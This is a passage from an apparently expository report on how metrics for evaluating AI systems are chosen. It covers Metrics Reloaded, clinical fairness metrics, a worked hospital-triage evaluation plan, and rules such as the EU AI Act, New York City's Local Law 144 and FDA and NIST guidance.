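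Serious errors may be too rare for this approach. London's Metropolitan Police also use live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the police recorded ten false alerts from 3.1 million images in their annual report, and eight of those alerts involved Black or ethnic minority people. The 95% interval for that 80% share runs from 49% to 94%, and interpreting the share also requires knowing the ethnic mix of the people scanned. At that rate, the police would need about six years of alerts to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. A staged test with volunteers could measure the software's error rates by group before the next deployment.

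## Procedures and legal rules for selecting metrics

An organisation that picks its metrics after seeing the results can usually find some that make its system look good. Following a written procedure to choose them before the test makes this harder. Researchers have developed such a procedure for medical images, and lawmakers have begun to regulate parts of metric selection.

### Metrics Reloaded

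Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, describe a procedure for AI that analyses medical and biological images. *Nature Methods* published the final version in 2024. It starts from the medical problem instead of the model or the metric that a field customarily uses:

1. Decide what kind of task it is: labelling a whole image, finding objects, outlining a region, or finding and outlining separate objects.
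2. Fill in a "problem fingerprint", a list of the properties that affect the choice of metric. For example, are some errors worse than others? Are the structures small? Do the test cases have the same prevalence as the target population?
3. Follow a decision tree in which each answer adds a metric or rules one out.
4. Apply the metrics correctly, for example by averaging within each hospital or patient first when some contribute many more images than others.

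The first step matters because a metric for the wrong task can hide serious failures. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 9,500 pixels and five of 100 pixels each. A model that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses the other five has a Dice score of 0.97, although it found only one of the six tumours.

For a model that labels whole images, the procedure has four steps. Suppose the model sorts photographs of moles into harmless, precancerous and cancerous. Some errors are worse than others, so the first step leads to expected cost. This metric multiplies the share of cases with each kind of error by the cost of that error and adds up the results. If calling a cancerous mole harmless has a cost of 10 and calling a harmless mole precancerous has a cost of 1, a model that makes 10 errors of the first kind and 90 of the second in 1,000 photographs has an expected cost of 0.19. A model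 that makes 40 errors of the first kind and 60 of the second has the same accuracy, 90%, but an expected cost of 0.46.

The second stop adds a metric for each class, such as sensitivity for cancer. The third adds a metric that covers all thresholds, normally AUROC. The fourth adds a calibration measure if users will rely on the probabilities.

The procedure came out of a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and revise the proposals in between. The process took two and a half years, with five workshops and nine surveys. The consortium had 73 experts, and 156 researchers contributed in total. Each part of the decision tree needed more than 75% agreement, and median agreement was 93%. Members disagreed most about calibration, because some thought that separate calibration measures had little value.

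Maier-Hein and colleagues relied on expert consensus, public feedback and trial applications to recommend metrics because, as they acknowledge, nobody can test whether one set of metrics is better than another. Agreement among experts does not prove that the recommended metrics are the best ones.

The decision tree allows accuracy, balanced accuracy and F-scores, as well as average precision in some cases. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, a later review, rejects F1 and finds that measures of this kind are improper at most clinical thresholds. Although five researchers worked on both projects, the recommendations differ, perhaps partly because the later review concerns models whose probabilities guide treatment.

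The procedure is also less useful for addressing bias. It covers metrics that compare outputs with labels, so biased labels can go undetected at every step. Maier-Hein and colleagues stress that evaluators should check subgroups, but the tree doesn't specify which groups to check or how large a gap is acceptable.

### How product teams choose

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, 2022) summarises interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Some teams reused their existing metrics for overall performance, such as word error rate for speech recognition. Most had no standard metric, and some thought their usual one was unsuitable for judging fairness. Choosing a metric took long discussions, which often exposed disagreements about what the system was for.

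The teams wanted to know which groups were most at risk, but they normally dealt with customers and users and had little contact with other people their systems affected. They usually asked users for feedback on a product, not for help designing the evaluation. Many teams therefore relied on their own members' experiences. When they had to choose between groups, they considered the severity of the harm, but also how easy the data would be to collect, how a failure would look in a newspaper headline, and which markets mattered most to the company.

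Evidence from three companies can't show how common these habits are. But the habits make it easy to overlook people who are neither customers nor users, such as someone in a police database whom facial recognition wrongly matches.

### Fairness metrics in clinical AI

A team looking for a ready-made fairness metric will find too many to choose from easily. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Only 19 of the 63 metrics were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions that use the model do more good than harm. Few studies had tested how the metrics behave on medical data, and confidence intervals were rare.

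The reviewers sorted the metrics into three levels.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recommended under stated conditions | Gap in AUROC, together with a calibration measure; net benefit in each group; gap in flag rates among people with the same legitimate risk factors |
| Use with caution | Gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate, reported together; sensitivity in the worst-served group; gaps in calibration error |
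| Inadvisable | Gaps in accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 or AUPRC; sensitivity and false positive gaps merged into one number; AUROC for pairs that cross groups |

In the last entry, Matos and colleagues reject cross-group AUROC because it has hardly been tested in clinical research, not because they found it wrong. In the earlier example, a calibration plot for each group would also have exposed the hidden problem that the cross-group values revealed, so the recommended pairing is a reasonable substitute.

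Of the 63 metrics, 48 measure a model's performance against recorded outcomes, so using them assumes that those outcomes are a fair standard. The reviewers advise evaluators to question that assumption first. If the recorded outcomes reflect unequal access to care, a metric that doesn't use them, such as the share of each group that the model flags, may be more informative.

Matos and colleagues also doubt that equality should be the main goal. A gap of 0.10 in AUROC may mean something different between 0.90 and 0.80 than between 0.70 and 0.60. They favour a minimum acceptable performance for every group, which has the advantage that nobody can meet it by making the system worse for the group it serves best.

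Published models are rarely evaluated with any fairness metric. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none of them evaluated one.

### Asking people which errors matter

Few patients could say whether they prefer net benefit or F1, but most can compare two outcomes. An evaluator might ask, "Would you accept ten needless urgent assessments to find one more patient who needs urgent care?" The evaluator then raises the number after a yes and lowers it after a no. Each answer halves the remaining range, so five questions narrow a range of 1 to 33 down to a width of one. The final number sets the threshold, as it did for ovarian surgery.

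*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani et al., 2019) develops the mathematics for finding a metric by asking people which of two classifiers they prefer. The method assumes that people answer fairly consistently and that a simple trade-off between errors describes what they want.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online participants the predictions of two models and asked which model discriminated more. A program chose each new pair to distinguish between several definitions of fairness, then identified the definition that best fitted each person's answers. The simplest definition, under which each group gets the same share of positive predictions, fitted best overall. This was true for predictions of both crime and skin cancer, and remained true when the researchers explained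 the alternatives.

The result doesn't settle which metric to use. The participants were online workers who didn't have to live with the consequences of the predictions they judged, as defendants or patients would. Equal shares would also be a strange aim for skin cancer, which is much more common in some groups than in others. When choosing a threshold, it is better to ask people about concrete consequences they may suffer than to ask which set of predictions looks fair.

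### A worked example: hospital triage

Suppose an emergency department has 40,000 visits a year, of which about 10% are urgent. It is considering a tool that estimates each arriving patient's probability of needing urgent treatment and flags some patients for immediate assessment by a doctor. Nurses now decide which patients to flag. The hospital writes its evaluation plan before anyone sees how the tool performs.

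If the tool misses an urgent patient, that patient waits and may get worse. A false alarm does the flagged patient little harm but makes everyone else in the waiting room wait longer. A panel of patients and staff answers questions like the one above and agrees to accept 19 needless assessments for each urgent patient found, so the threshold is 1/20, or 5%.

The hospital counts a visit as urgent if the patient received a time-critical treatment within four hours, or died or entered intensive care within 24 hours. Hospital admission would be an easy label, but it depends on how many beds are free. Deterioration would be a poor label because patients who get prompt treatment often don't deteriorate.

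This label can still miss urgent patients whom staff sent home. Doctors who can't see the tool's scores review 1,000 visits recorded as non-urgent in each group, including any return visits. At five minutes each, this takes about 83 hours per group. If 10% of all visits are recorded as urgent and 2% of the rest turn out to have been urgent, the records miss about 15% of urgent visits (1.8 of 11.8 per 100 visits).

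The hospital chooses net benefit at the 5% threshold as its main metric because that metric uses the panel's exchange rate. It compares the tool with the nurses' triage, and runs the tool on a year of old records that the developer didn't use for training.

The hospital examines six groups, including people aged 75 or over, whose symptoms are often unusual, and people who need an interpreter. Urgent visits are more common among older patients, so the usual fairness criteria can't all hold at once. Because missing an urgent patient is the worst error, the hospital sets a minimum sensitivity for each group. It also reports each group's false positive rate, calibration and net benefit.

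The hospital draws 250 urgent visits from each group and allows at most 33 misses. A group with a true sensitivity of 90% exceeds that limit only about 4% of the time, while a group at 85% exceeds it about 76% of the time. If all six groups have a true sensitivity of 90%, the chance that at least one fails is roughly one in five, which the hospital accepts because a failure only leads to an extra check. Patients who need an interpreter make up 3% of visits, or about 120 urgent visits a year, so collecting 250 takes 25 months of records.

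After launch, managers will track the share of flagged patients who see a doctor within ten minutes. Raising the tool's flagging threshold would improve this KPI, because doctors would have fewer flagged patients to see. The hospital therefore also tracks the number of urgent patients the tool did not flag.

**The values that trigger action.**

| Measure | Limit | If the result is worse |
|---|---|---|
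| Urgent visits among those recorded as non-urgent, in each group | 2% | Correct the label before scoring the tool |
| Gain in net benefit over the nurses | 95% interval entirely above zero | Do not launch |
| Misses in each group, compared with the nurses | Not significantly more | Do not launch |
| Misses in each group | 33 of 250 | Launch only if a second nurse assesses every unflagged patient in that group |
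| Urgent patients not flagged after launch | 40 in a month | Suspend the tool and investigate |

Now the hospital looks at the results. The label passes its check.

| Per 40,000 visits | Nurses | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients flagged, of 4,000 | 3,400 | 3,680 |
| False alarms | 7,200 | 10,800 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 72.2% |
| Net benefit | 0.0755 | 0.0778 |

The tool finds 280 more urgent patients and raises 3,600 more false alarms. If 19 false alarms offset one urgent patient found, the false alarms cancel out 189 of the extra patients, leaving a gain equivalent to finding about 91 more urgent patients a year. Even if the interval excludes zero, an evaluator who had chosen accuracy would have rejected the tool.

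Among patients who need an interpreter, the tool misses 43 of 250, which is over the limit. The nurses missed 50, so the tool is no worse than existing care, and abandoning it would not help this group. Under the plan, the hospital launches the tool with the second check. Only about three patients a day need an interpreter, and the tool flags some of them, so the check adds about two assessments a day. If the hospital had written this rule after seeing the results, the rule would have looked like an excuse to launch the tool.

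If the tool keeps performing as it did on the old records, it will miss about 27 urgent patients a month. A limit of 40 misses a month should rarely cause a false alarm, but if the miss rate doubles, the hospital will almost certainly notice within a month. The interpreter group has only about ten urgent visits a month, so the hospital has to judge the tool's performance on that group over a much longer period.

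The numbers are invented, and another hospital could reasonably choose a different ratio or a stricter minimum. The plan also depends on whether staff can handle 40 flagged patients a day instead of 29. If they can't, delays will grow and the 19-to-one ratio will no longer reflect the harm a false alarm does.

### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 9 requires developers to test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance and suited to its purpose. Article 15 requires them to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in its instructions for use.

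None of these articles names a metric or a minimum score. The Act also doesn't define "sufficiently", so a developer has to decide whether the data need the right proportions, enough cases from each group, or coverage of every condition. But the Act does refer to the setting of use, so a developer can't defend a dataset just by showing that it represents a whole country, because it may not represent the hospital where the system will run.

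These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for the uses the Act lists as high-risk is 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and emergency triage. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028.

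Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers partly wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready first. Those standards could turn "sufficiently representative" into specific tests, so the committees that write the standards may make much of the practical choice.

The amendment also makes some evaluations easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Developers need data on people's ethnicity to report sensitivity by ethnicity.

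### New York City's hiring law

New York City took the opposite approach. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool every year and must publish a summary. The law prescribes the metric:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group**

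*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

Calculating the impact ratio doesn't require data on who would have done the job well, which employers seldom have for people they rejected. Without that data, the ratio can't show whether a tool chooses suitable people, and even selecting applicants at random would give a ratio close to 1.

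If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 255 men and 245 women score above the median. That is 49% of women and 51% of men, a ratio of 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, then 3% of women and 7% of men get an interview, a ratio of 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues say one of the audits' main faults is that their metrics don't match the way employers use the tools.

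Audits also cover only sex and race or ethnicity, not age or disability. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), from the city agency that enforces the law, lets auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the National Law Review, they must still publish their reason, the number of applicants in that category and its selection or scoring rate. A reader can therefore work out the missing ratio.

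A percentage cutoff is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to analyze. The auditor may leave out a group of 190 among 10,000 applicants, which is large enough to reveal a serious gap, but must include a group of three among 100 applicants, even though its ratio means almost nothing.

Missing data can matter even more. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 80 of another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. If those 80 were all men and the 120 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.59. This is an extreme case, but Gerchick and colleagues found in 116 audits that the missing applicants could often push a tool's ratio below four-fifths. Auditors have to report how many people they left out because of missing data, but they don't have to calculate the range of ratios those people could produce.

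Few employers publish audits. The 116 audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this problem. An earlier set of 13 audit reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. These ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with bad results have more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

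Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city agency. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. When the staff made test calls to the city's complaint line about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner more interested in algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would use the same impact ratio.

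### US guidance on medical devices and measurement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on the evidence that medical device makers should submit. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it should expect questions from the agency. A January 2025 draft on devices that use AI recommends test data that represent the intended patients, and results with confidence intervals for relevant subgroups. Under the draft, manufacturers choose the metric but have to show that it suits the device's intended use.

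The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on planned updates more closely resembles the hospital's evaluation plan. A manufacturer can ask for advance approval of future changes to a model if it specifies how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The manufacturer must therefore commit to those criteria before it knows how the updated model performs.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary and applies to any kind of AI. It recommends choosing metrics for the most significant risks first, documenting risks that the organisation can't or won't measure, and regularly reviewing whether the metrics are still appropriate. Documenting unmeasured risks makes their omission easier to challenge.

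### Whether a law should name the metric

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Names a metric? | Requires a reason for the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 15 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Yes, the metrics must suit the purpose |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yes, the impact ratio | No, except for leaving out a small group |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Not binding; draft of January 2025 and final guidance of December 2024 | No | Yes, for the device's intended use |
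| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | No | Recommended |

Prescribing a metric makes results comparable and prevents companies from choosing the formula that makes them look best. Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by different firms into one dataset largely because every audit had to report the same ratio.

Even comparable numbers can all be wrong in the same way. The Society of Actuaries' comparison of care-management tools had this problem because it scored them all on cost. If a legislature writes such a measure into law, the measure becomes harder to replace, and developers will design their systems to score well on it.

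A rule that requires only a justification avoids that danger, but someone competent must judge the justification. New York's agency missed most of the problems in audits that follow a fixed formula. Regulators with similar resources would probably struggle even more to judge hundreds of different arguments about which metric suits which purpose.

Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by prescribing the counts that companies must publish instead of a single ratio. For a medical model, companies would publish the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group at the threshold in use, along with the number of people whose group or outcome is unknown. Readers could then calculate sensitivity, precision, net benefit or any other measure based on that threshold, and companies would still have to explain which one they relied on. For a hiring tool, companies would publish the number of applicants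 and the number selected in each group at the employer's actual cut-off, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Very small groups would need protection, because exact counts could reveal individuals.
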